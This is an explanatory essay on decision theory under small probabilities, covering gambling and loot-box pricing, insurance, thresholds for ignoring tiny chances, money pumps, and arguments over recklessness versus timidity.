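She can make such a bet out of ordinary ones. Say that she has $100 and plays a fair game in which her wealth goes up and down by small amounts. She plans to quit if she falls to $99 or reaches $199. This plan gives her the 1% chance of winning $99, so she starts to play. Ninety-nine times out of 100, she falls to $99. But then a plan to quit at $98 or $198 looks just as attractive, so she keeps playing. If she reaches her upper target instead, she finds a new plan there too.

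The theorem covers games with any average rate of loss. If the odds are against her and she can't play once her money runs out, she will go bankrupt with probability one. Nobody deceives her about the odds, and each plan gives her a real chance of winning. She loses because at every step she compares stopping with a plan she won't carry out.

The same reasoning leads her to reject a sure profit. If she owns an option that she could exercise today for a gain, she always prefers to wait, so she never exercises it. A risk-loving expected utility maximizer doesn't behave this way unless her utility function is extremely convex. With any ordinary power or exponential function, she will walk away from games with large enough average losses and small enough swings.

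Real casinos offer suitable bets. A $1 bet on a single number in French roulette has a one in 37 chance of winning $35, so it loses about three cents on average. The possible win counts for 2.18 to Tversky and Kahneman's median student, and the possible loss counts for 2.02. Ebert and Strack found that a naive gambler with these preferences would keep playing for as many rounds as the casino allowed. They call this prediction unrealistic, because people leave casinos, and take it as a reason to doubt the standard model.

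The result depends on the lopsided bets. A gambler who can play only a few rounds, at even odds and for large, fixed stakes, will eventually have too few rounds left to build a lopsided bet, and will then stop. She would also behave differently if she could commit to her plan in advance or foresaw that she would abandon it.

### Loot boxes and the limits on losses

Video games sell something close to these gambles. Players of Genshin Impact, a game that earned $3 billion in its first year, can pay about $2 for a "loot box" with a 0.6% chance of containing a rare weapon. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022) derives the most profitable way to sell an item to a buyer who gives small chances extra weight. If the buyer is naive, the seller earns the most by offering a box with the same chance of success every time. She always believes that the next box she buys will be her last, but she keeps buying until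 she wins.

Suppose the weapon is worth $100 to her. In Gan's model, money counts linearly, so with Tversky and Kahneman's weights and their factor of 2.25 for losses, a 0.6% chance of getting it is worth $1.84. If she fails, the next box is just as attractive. She needs 167 boxes on average, so at that price she can expect to spend about $306 on something she values at $100.

A sophisticated buyer foresees this and fears an enormous total bill, because she gives that small chance extra weight too. For her, the best scheme adds a guarantee that, after a fixed number of failures, she can buy the item outright at a price equal to its value to her. Genshin Impact has a similar rule, under which a player who has bought 90 boxes without success, as happens 58% of the time, is sure to get the weapon. Games sold boxes at constant odds until Granblue Fantasy introduced such a guarantee in 2016, and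 many others copied it. This suggests that many players aren't entirely naive, although companies may have had other reasons.

The law is part of what limits how much sellers can take from real customers. Many countries forbid game companies to pay money to players. Gan explains that if payments could go both ways, as in a casino, the seller's possible profit would be unlimited. A ban on cash prizes doesn't work if players can sell what they win. In 2018 the Dutch gambling authority examined ten games and found that four broke the law because players could trade the prizes outside the game.

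The size of the prize a seller can pay also limits the price of a ticket. In the table of tickets, the price rises from $28 to $1,913 only if the prize rises from a million dollars to a trillion, which no one could pay. A buyer who suspects this will have less confidence in the largest prizes, and a buyer who ignores chances of one in a billion won't want the ticket at all. Finally, a buyer can't spend more than her budget. According to Hinnosaar, her budget determines a seller's profit much more than the value of what he sells does. But this limit does little to protect a gambler who stops only when her money is gone.

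### Insurance worth buying

The same weights can lead people to good decisions about losses. Suppose someone has $100,000, including a $90,000 house, and faces a 1% chance that a fire will destroy the house. The average loss is $900. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, she should pay up to $2,276 for full insurance, so an insurer who charges $1,500 is making a genuine offer.

Tversky and Kahneman's median student would pay up to about $2,299, almost exactly as much, but for a different reason. In prospect theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so large risks look milder than they are. Using plain probabilities, the student would value the insurance at only $480 and refuse it. Giving a 1% chance a weight of 0.04 corrects for the reduced sensitivity to large losses.

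The correction is too large for small losses. The student would pay about $26 to insure a $1,000 laptop against a 1% chance of theft, while the homeowner with logarithmic utility would pay just over $10. A shop charging $20 for the policy would sell it to the student, who would be better off without it.

People often refuse insurance that they ought to buy against rare disasters. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami describe work on floods, earthquakes and hurricanes that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978. The researchers offered subjects insurance against a series of losses, each larger and less likely than the last, with the average loss held constant. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought insurance, even when the premium was less than the average loss. An expected utility maximizer with concave utility would have bought it every time, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula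 predicts that people would be most willing to insure against the rarest disasters.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that some people look mainly at the size of the loss and buy the insurance, while others, apparently the majority, look first at the probability and ignore the risk if it is low enough. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that most homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes had never considered how they would recover from one.

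## Treating small chances as zero

Suppose somebody decides to count every chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero, so that strangers with wild promises can't tempt him. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen describes a game he would agree to play. A friend rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19 she pays him a cent, and on a 20 he owes her more money than he has. He accepts because his rule treats the chance of rolling a 20 as zero, which leaves only the rolls that win him a cent.

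Branwen writes that the friend walks away with everything on the fifth roll, though this usually takes longer. The player has a 23% chance of ruin within 5 rolls, 64% within 20 and 92% within 50, and the most he can win in 50 rolls is 50 cents.

The same argument applies to a lower threshold, because the friend can use a die with more faces, but she then needs many more rolls to ruin the player. If he ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 or less, she needs about 6,900 rolls for an even chance of ruining him. If he ignores only chances of one in a quadrillion or less, she needs about 22 million years at one roll a second.

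### How small is small enough?

The idea is almost as old as the St Petersburg game. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects the thresholds that later writers proposed:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within the next 24 hours, which reasonable people usually ignore.
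- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old's.
- The philosopher Bradley Monton ignores the chance that a fair coin lands tails at least 50 times in a row, which is 1 in 1.1 quadrillion. (Kosonen gives his threshold as approximately 1 in 2 quadrillion.)

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that an agent ought to ignore such small chances, whatever is at stake. He reasons that expected utility maximizers who meet muggers or St Petersburg dealers will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He leaves each person to choose a threshold. Kosonen finds this freedom reasonable for private preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which option is really better.

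The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith makes the weaker claim that rationality permits ignoring small chances but doesn't require it. His threshold for ignoring them can vary with the situation, and it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. He argues that ignoring small chances gives a definite value to the Pasadena game. This game is a relative of the St Petersburg game, but its possible wins alternate with losses, and its expected value depends on the order in which one adds them.

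Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds both stop the stranger who wants $20, since the agent gives him one chance in a quadrillion. Monton's threshold, the chance of 50 tails, doesn't stop him because it is slightly lower than one in a quadrillion. It does stop Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal gave one chance in 10 quadrillion. With a low threshold, whether the agent pays therefore still depends on the difference between two credences that the agent can't tell apart.

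### Small chances that add up

Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N, and the player receives that many dollars. If N is 20,000, the average payout is $9,999.50 and the worst result is a loss of one dollar. But each of the 20,002 results has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000, so a player who uses Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them.

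Branwen suggests a die that exploits the same weakness. It has 100 faces. Two of them pay the player a cent, and on each of the other 98 he loses a fortune of a slightly different size. If he ignores outcomes with a chance of 1 in 100 or less, he counts the cent, which has a chance of 2 in 100, but ignores every loss, because each has a chance of only 1 in 100. He therefore sees no danger in the game, even though he has a 98% chance of losing a fortune.

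Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. This keeps irrelevant details from increasing the number of outcomes, but it doesn't help here, because people prefer $5,001 to $5,000. The agent could also lower its threshold until at least one outcome is likely enough to count. That works for Pruss's game but fails for an ideal dart, which has zero probability of hitting any particular point on the board.

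*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. With bands of $100, every full band in Pruss's game has a chance of about 1 in 200, and the 98 fortunes merge into one very probable disaster. The agent still has to choose how wide the bands are. A band that runs from an ordinary pay rise to the mugger's 100 quadrillion dollars is probable enough to count, and averaging over it brings back the mugger's full expected value. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that the results of ignoring small chances inescapably depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

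A risk can also be divided over time. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting in the next century, spread evenly over the years. For each threshold, the table shows whether a town using it would count the danger when deciding about a shorter period.

| Period | Chance of bursting | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 in 9,950 | counts | counts | counts |
| Month | 1 in 119,000 | ignores | counts | counts |
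| Day | 1 in 3.6 million | ignores | ignores | counts |
| Minute | 1 in 5.2 billion | ignores | ignores | counts |

A town using Buffon's threshold would pay for repairs if it decided once a year, but never if it decided once a month. With Monton's threshold, the town would treat the danger as zero only over periods shorter than about a third of a millisecond, which are too short for anyone to make decisions about. His threshold is low enough to avoid most practical problems of this kind, but too low to screen out the $20 stranger.

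Separate dangers can add up in the same way. A commenter on the online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines that unhealthy food raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. Someone who considers the diseases one by one ignores them all, although the chance of getting at least one is about 63%. The same commenter proposes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. Every ticket holder receives $1, except one randomly chosen "winner", who must pay $20,000. People who ignore chances of 1 in 10,000 would all take a ticket, and the organizer would make $10,001.

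Smith and Monton respond to such problems by arguing that an agent should judge similar choices together, much as an agent can keep a running total when a mugger splits up a request. If the die player considers even two rolls together, he sees that his chance of ruin is 9.75%, which is above his threshold, so he refuses. The Inverse Lottery is harder to avoid, because each person takes only one ticket and has no series of choices to combine. Kosonen raises the same difficulty for ethics, where a policy might give each person a small benefit and a negligible chance of terrible harm, yet be almost certain to harm somebody.

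### Ignoring only the extremes

An agent that ignores an outcome has to reassign its probability, and the obvious method is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. Kosonen shows that this can make a worse gamble look better. In her example, the agent ignores chances below 3%, and a computer draws a number from 1 to 100.

| Number | Chance | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|---|
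| 1–49 | 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | 49% | $0 | $0 |

Gamble B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the agent deletes the $100 prize from both, which leaves A with 50 numbers that pay $10 and 49 that pay nothing, and B with 49 of each. It values A at $5.05 and B at $5, so it chooses A.

Tail discounting avoids this mistake. The agent orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, cuts probability equal to the threshold from each end, scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates the expected utility. If two gambles tie, it compares their ordinary expected utilities. When the agent cuts 3% from each end of A and B, it values both at $5.11. It then chooses B, which is worth $6.90 on average, compared with $6 for A.

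This method also handles Pruss's game. With Buffon's threshold, the agent cuts off roughly the two lowest and the two highest numbers, and the average stays at $9,999.50. A St Petersburg ticket is worth about $13.36 with Buffon's threshold, $17.19 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's.

The mugger can still win if the agent already has some hope of an even better outcome. Suppose Pascal uses Buffon's threshold and gives himself one chance in 1,000 of a heaven worth 10^20 happy days. He ranks heaven above the mugger's 10^18 days, so the slice he cuts off the top is all heaven. The mugger's promise lies below the cut and counts at its full probability. It is again worth about 100 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

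He could avoid this by looking only at what each choice adds to the life he would have had anyway. The mugger's days would then be the extreme outcome, and he would ignore them. But Kosonen notes that a method that ignores background prospects in this way must sometimes prefer a dominated gamble, the same flaw that sellers of split prizes can exploit.

Comparing options two at a time and ignoring unlikely situations leads to a different problem. Suppose the agent ignores chances below 2%, and a computer again draws a number from 1 to 100. Gamble A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

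- Between A and B, the 2% chance of $1,000 counts. It is worth $20, so the agent prefers A.
- Between B and C, the agent ignores the 1% chance of $1,000 and prefers B's $10 to C's $1.
- Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different pairs of prizes, so each is a separate 1% chance. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to nothing.

These preferences run in a circle, like those of the academic with her three contracts.

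Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that an agent who uses any exact procedure to decide which small chances to ignore will either make reckless choices much like those of an expected value maximizer or have circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. A defender of tail discounting could accept some recklessness, since Pascal is in danger only because he already hopes for heaven. But many people have similar hopes, and a rule meant to stop muggers should work for them too.

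### Paying to be left alone

An agent whose preferences don't run in a circle can still lose money to a dealer if it violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer any given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing otherwise. The majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with the sure 3,000 violate independence, since dividing both chances by four is equivalent to giving people a one-in-four chance of facing the original choice.

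*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a series of trades that exploits such preferences. Suppose Tversky and Kahneman's median student has a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she would have an 80% chance of $4,000. A dealer offers to go away if she pays him $20 now. If she refuses and reaches the second round, he will offer her a sure $3,000 for the ticket. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay now gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. By her formulas this is worth about $737, compared with $869 for the 20% chance of $4,000 she has if the dealer leaves, so she pays. If she had turned down both offers, she would have kept the same ticket and her $20.

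Another money pump works against people with a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Buchak argues that these preferences are rational.

Suppose a coin toss will give such a person either the three-way gamble or the 11% chance. Whichever she gets, she would pay the dealer $40 to swap it for the option she likes better. Yet before the toss, her overall odds of each prize are the same whether she swaps after either result or never swaps. She foresees that she will spend $40 without improving those odds, so she pays the dealer $20 in advance not to offer the swap, even though she could have refused every offer for free.

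An agent that ignores small chances also violates independence, because adding a likely result to a gamble can push the probability of the gamble's worst outcome below the threshold. In an example of Kosonen's, the agent cuts 1% of the probability from each tail. It has a 98% chance of receiving $1 and a 2% chance of facing a coin toss that either wins it $1 or loses it $1 million. If the agent faces the toss, a dealer will offer to cancel it for free. The dealer also offers to leave now for one cent, which would remove the option to cancel.

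The agent would accept the cancellation, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above its threshold. Looking ahead, it sees that if the dealer stays, it has a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, which it values at slightly less than 99 cents after cutting off the tails. If he leaves, it has a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. It values this at a full dollar, because the loss falls in the tail it cuts off. It therefore pays a cent to make the dealer leave, although he would have saved it from the loss, and it would do the same if the possible loss were a trillion dollars.

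The dealer can't earn much this way, because the most he can charge is about the threshold multiplied by the good outcome. With Buffon's threshold he could charge a dollar if the agent usually received $10,000, while with Monton's the agent would usually have to receive about $11 trillion before he could charge a cent. The agent's willingness to pay for a worse position is more troubling than the fee. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that this pump makes it less plausible that one should ignore small chances at all.

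Kosonen also describes a near-pump in which an agent will pay a substantial sum to raise the chance of a great prize from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. She finds this less worrying because the agent does get something for its money.

### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

How well an agent resists these dealers depends on how it treats its own later choices. It can consider only the current offer, predict its later choices and take them into account, or choose a plan and stick to it. The table includes a reversed version of the independence pump, in which the dealer first sells the agent a safer gamble and later charges it to swap back.

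| Pump | Considers only the current offer | Looks ahead | Sticks to a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dean's contracts, one swap at a time | pays | safe | safe |
| The dean's contracts, announced in advance | safe | pays | safe |
| Independence pump | safe | pays | safe |
| Reversed independence pump | pays | safe | safe |
| Paying to cross the threshold | pays | pays | pays |

The independence pump works because the agent looks ahead, predicts its own sensible choice and pays to prevent it. An agent that ignored the future would be safe from this pump, but the reversed pump would exploit it. Neither foresight nor a plan can help with the threshold, because the agent makes only one choice there.

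Sticking to a plan works against every pump with more than one step, but critics doubt that a rational agent can do it. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that once the agent has turned down the dealer's first offer, it no longer has a reason to follow the plan, and following it would mean choosing against its own preference. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the old ones were flawed. It could bind itself to the plan, but that is an extra option that the original situation doesn't include. Nor should the agent care about having avoided a pump for its own sake, since money already lost is no reason to choose one option over another now.

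These objections are less convincing when applied to the student with the two-round ticket. To keep to her plan, she only has to turn down a sure $3,000 for an 80% chance of $4,000, a gamble worth $3,200 on average that many sensible people would take. Kosonen's agent would have to go through with a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million when it could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen argues that no plan makes that reasonable. Even an agent that can't stick to plans would commit itself to the toss in advance if somebody let it. So planning gives people with nonlinear weights a fairly good defence, but it does little for people who ignore small chances.

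### How often will the chance come up?

All the thresholds so far look somewhat arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive one from the long-run defence of expected value. The agent multiplies a chance by the number of such deals it could take in its life, and ignores the chance if the result is less than one.

Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with one chance in 10^21 of keeping his word. An agent that accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that even one of them produced the promised lives would be about two in a trillion. In a grimmer example from Kosonen, Satan visits a planet every fifty years and offers a gamble that will bring either paradise or fifty years of torture. The chance that paradise ever comes is one in a googolplex, but the inhabitants maximize expected utility, so they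 accept 20 million times and suffer for a billion years. Long-run results can't justify maximizing expected value in cases like these, because a policy of refusing will almost certainly turn out better.

The cutoff of one is much too high for ordinary risks, though. A player who plans to roll Branwen's die 19 times expects to lose 0.95 times, so he ignores the danger despite a 62% chance of ruin. The essay acknowledges that the same cutoff implies people shouldn't wear seat belts. It suggests that a cautious agent might lower the cutoff to, say, 0.001, but a commenter replies that the agent is then again just choosing a level at which to stop worrying.

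Another objection is that the rule has an abrupt cutoff. Under the rule, someone who lives 80 years should ignore a nearly infinite harm that happens once every 80.01 years on average, but should devote his life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Gradually reducing the weight of rarer harms doesn't help much, because a large enough harm still dominates the decision until its weight reaches zero. A person also has to decide which risks to group together, because he may expect less than one serious car crash and less than one house fire, but more than one disaster of some kind.

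The rule also depends on whose gambles one counts. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If she gets this opportunity once, the expected number of successes is 0.01, so she ignores the chance and saves one life. If 10,000 donors each reason this way, they save 10,000 people, when they could have saved about 100,000 by taking the risk. She should therefore count the other donors' gambles along with her own. But if everyone alive could make a deal every second for 60 years, there would be about 10^19 deals. An agent who counted them all could ignore only chances below about one in 10^19, so she would give the stranger the $20 he asks for.

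### An opportunity below Buffon's threshold

*Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, describes a real opportunity of this kind. It reports an estimate, which it calls conservative, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, even if future generations count for nothing. A donor who used Buffon's threshold to ignore small chances of making a difference would give nothing, but one who used Condorcet's would count the opportunity, because 1 in 100,000 is more than 1 in 144,768.

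Tail discounting doesn't rule out efforts to reduce the risk of extinction, even at Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1 in 100, cutting off the worst 1 in 10,000 removes only a hundredth of it, so the agent still sees extinction as a serious possibility and gives full credit for any reduction.

A person who gives $1,000 provides a millionth of the money and, on the same estimate, lowers the risk by about 1 in 100 billion. Ignoring unlikely differences would rule out that donation under both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, although a million such donations would pay for the whole programme. Kosonen considers the view that donors should ask what they can achieve together, but she sees problems with it too.

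## The devil's 50,000 trades: what every rule must give up

Every rule so far goes wrong somewhere, and a story by Beckstead and Thomas shows how little room there is for a better one. God gives a dying woman, who knows there is no afterlife, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. She accepts, and he then offers 100 years at a slightly lower chance. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

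| Trades | Years of life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.67% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Within an hour, she makes 50,000 trades with the devil, and she dies that night. He never lied to her about the odds. Each trade looks excellent on its own because it offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk, but together the trades replace a sure year of life with almost certain death.

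### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show why any way of ranking prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A timid rule sometimes lets an agent refuse a larger payoff, no matter how much larger, to avoid a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".

The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose a rule isn't timid. Then there is some definition of "slight" under which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Say that a fall of 0.1% counts as slight.
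2. Take any sure payoff and any small chance, such as one in a trillion. Cutting the probability by 0.1% at a time gets from certainty to one in a trillion in 27,618 cuts (the last one a little smaller).
3. After each cut, some larger payoff makes the new prospect better than the one before.
4. If the rule is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite payoff is better than the sure payoff. The same reasoning works for every sure payoff and every chance above zero, so the rule is reckless.

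Slight cuts can take the chance below a threshold, even though a series of ever-smaller cuts could approach it without passing it. Any definition of "slight" has to count the probabilities in some range around the threshold as close to it. Once the chance is in that range, one cut can bring it to the threshold and the next can take it below.

A non-transitive rule would let the woman accept every trade and still prefer her first ticket to her last. The devil could then sell her the first ticket back for a fee and start again, as the dean did with the academic's contracts. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour non-transitivity, but they accept that their argument makes it somewhat more credible by raising further problems for the alternatives.

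The same three flaws appear when the payoffs are years of suffering. A negatively reckless agent accepts any number of years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. A negatively timid agent sometimes refuses to exchange a risk of enormous suffering for a slightly higher risk of far less, which Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to defend than ordinary timidity.

### When different agents stop trading

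Under expected utility theory, a rule is reckless if utility has no ceiling. For any sure payoff x and chance p, some payoff y has more than 1/p times the utility of x, so p·u(y) is greater than u(x). If utility has a ceiling, the rule is timid, because some payoff is already so close to the ceiling that no prize could make up for cutting the chance of winning by 0.1%.

The table shows how far five agents go if they judge each trade as it comes. Here x is the number of years on the ticket.

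| How the agent values a ticket | Last ticket taken | Chance that it works | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = x | 50,000th | 1 in 5 × 10^21 | reckless |
| u = log₁₀(x + 1) | 999th | 37% | reckless |
| u = x/(x + 100) | 5th | 99.5% | timid |
| u = x, with w(p) = p² | 50,000th | 1 in 5 × 10^21 | reckless |
| u = x, ignoring 1 in 10,000 at each end | 9,205th | 1 in 10,000 | timid |

The agent with logarithmic utility stops early only because this devil raises his offers too slowly. If he multiplied the number of digits by ten each time, instead of the number of years, she would keep trading until she had almost no chance of living. The agent with bounded utility stops at 100,000 years and would refuse even a googolplex of years at a chance 0.1% lower. An agent who cuts off the tails at Buffon's threshold is timid too, but she stops only after trading down to a 1 in 10,000 chance of living,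 so she also almost certainly dies that night.

The fourth agent follows Buchak's theory, which calls the weighting function a risk function, r(p), and uses it to describe how cautious an agent is, separately from how much she values each outcome. Caution alone doesn't prevent recklessness, because the value of a chance p of y years, r(p)·u(y), can still grow without limit unless utility has a ceiling. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p^2302 refuses all the devil's trades, but she would accept them all if he multiplied the years by eleven instead of ten.

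In ordinary expected utility theory, a very cautious agent has a very concave utility function, which may have a ceiling. In Buchak's theory, r already accounts for caution, so a ceiling on utility must mean that the outcomes stop getting much better. Buchak has also considered letting r(p) be zero for small chances, which would turn her theory into a threshold rule.

### The price of timidity

Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can upgrade the machine to save 10,000, but the new version fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. That upgrade seems well worth making. The next one raises the number saved to 100,000 when the machine works and lowers it to 998 when it fails. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has dropped only from 10% to 9.9%,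 but an agent who is timid about this case denies that the final machine is better than the original. She must therefore object to at least one upgrade, although each one multiplies the number of lives usually saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer life. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid rule faces this problem in some case of this kind.

Timid agents can also be strangely afraid of small losses. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides between the following results.

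| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

An agent chooses A to avoid the extra second of misery if 10^10 years brings her close enough to the upper limit of her utility. How close it must be depends on her utility function. For the agent with u = x/(x + 100), if a second of misery cancels a second of happiness, the extra years in B are worth about 30 seconds of misery, so she chooses B. If the smaller prize were a trillion years instead of 10^10, the extra years would be worth only a third of a second of misery, and she would choose A.

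An agent who cuts off the tails has no trouble with a coin toss, because 50% is far above the threshold. But near the threshold, she is more extreme than any of the others. She considers a chance of creating 10^80 lives no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is a trillionth of a percent above it.

Timidity doesn't always keep an agent away from long shots, either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past but can't rule out that their ancestors faked the records to hide centuries of horror. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the records are true, and another would help far fewer people, and only if the records are false. If the total value of history has a ceiling, the second policy can be better, because a world with a happy past is already near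 the ceiling and further benefits hardly count. If benefits count a million times less in that world, and the chance of a forgery is one in 1,000, then helping 10 million people if the records are false outranks helping 8 billion if they are true.

Timidity also makes distant events matter to choices on Earth. Suppose n people will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone on Earth does. A planner on Earth can choose between two projects. The first has a tiny probability q of creating n people, and can succeed only if the other galaxy is empty. The second creates a far larger number of people, N, if the other galaxy is inhabited. The second project may offer a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it looks far better. But if the planner counts everyone in the universe, the first project leads to n people with probability p + q, and the second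 to n + N people with probability p. Choosing the second project means accepting a slightly lower probability for an enormously larger payoff, and under every timid rule, some exchanges of this kind are not improvements.

### Ancient Egypt and a distant planet

Philosophers have long used a similar complaint against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, extends the objection to every rule that isn't reckless. (He calls recklessness "fanaticism".)

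With bounded utility, the facts about Egypt matter directly. Suppose utility is u = x/(x + 100), where x is all the good in history. If there has been none so far, an agent prefers one sure unit of good to a 1% chance of 200. If Egypt contributed 10,000 units, she prefers the gamble. Some other rules give the same answer when a fixed amount is added to every outcome, but even under those rules, how uncertain the agent is about the past can affect her choice.

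*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version of this argument involving the planet Kepler-186f, some 500 light years away. In it, a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers decides both what happens there and the result of a gamble on Earth. The agent can save one life for sure or take the gamble, which saves 999 lives if the wheel stops at 1 or 2.

| Number | Lives on the planet | Total with the sure option | Total with the gamble |
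|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 999 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1,000 | 998 | 999 | 998 |

Each total from 2 to 998 is as likely with the gamble as with the sure option. The only difference is that the gamble replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a total of 1 with the same chance of a total of 999. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure option, and an agent who respects stochastic dominance must prefer it. If she also thinks that Kepler-186f is irrelevant to her choice, she must prefer the gamble when the planet isn't there. With more numbers on the wheel and a larger prize, the argument works however small the chance of winning is.

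Wilkinson's own version doesn't need any link between the gamble and the distant events. The agent only has to be very uncertain how much value ancient Egypt contained, with extreme values fairly likely. For one kind of distribution he mentions, the spread must be at least the sure payoff divided by the gamble's chance of success. For a one-in-a-trillion gamble to dominate one sure life, the spread would have to be something like a trillion lives.

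He adds a case about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilization that archaeologists know less well than Egypt. If an agent who isn't reckless is uncertain about its history in the required way, she must prefer the gamble now. But she knows that if she spent years researching the Indus Valley, she would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever she found. It seems irrational to keep a preference that she is certain to drop once she learns more.

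Wilkinson also argues that rejecting recklessness leads to one of two problems. If no prize at a one-in-a-trillion chance beats saving 1,000 lives for sure, but some prize beats saving one life, then multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 can change which option is better, which is odd if every life counts equally. If no prize at that chance beats any sure benefit, however small, then between one in a trillion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

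### When the arguments for recklessness conflict

These arguments depend on principles that seem hard to deny, but some of the principles contradict each other. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes results by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell that use St Petersburg tickets to show this.

Imagine two such tickets, one for Earth and one for Kepler-186f, that depend on the same tosses of a dime. If the first head comes on toss n, each pays 2^n lives, so the total is 2 × 2^n. Now imagine two slightly worse tickets. A penny toss decides which of them pays one life, and the other pays 2 × 2^n − 1, so together they also pay 2 × 2^n. Taken separately, each has the same odds as an ordinary ticket, but every prize is one life smaller. By dominance, an ordinary ticket is better than a worse one. If distant events are irrelevant, two ordinary tickets must then be better than two worse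 ones, even though the totals are always identical. So nobody can consistently accept dominance and also treat distant uncertainty as irrelevant in every case.

The Indus Valley argument has a more serious problem. It assumes that one option can't be better than another if it would stop being better whatever the agent learned. By dominance, a ticket that pays one life more than an ordinary St Petersburg ticket is better than the ordinary ticket. But whatever finite number of lives the better ticket turns out to pay, a reckless agent will prefer an ordinary ticket to that number. So a reckless agent who respects dominance has to reject the assumption about learning, and Wilkinson's premises rule out his own conclusion.

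The argument from Egypt holds up better. A defender can restrict its principle to say that distant uncertainty is irrelevant only if it is independent of the choices at hand, so it no longer covers the tickets tied to the same dime. This weaker principle is consistent with dominance, and the two together still imply recklessness. A critic can reply that the original principle was the one that seemed obvious, and that the restriction needs its own justification.

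### The price of recklessness

Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust the feeling that recklessness is too absurd to need refuting. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people misjudge even a 1% chance this badly, their feelings about a 1 in a trillion chance aren't strong evidence.

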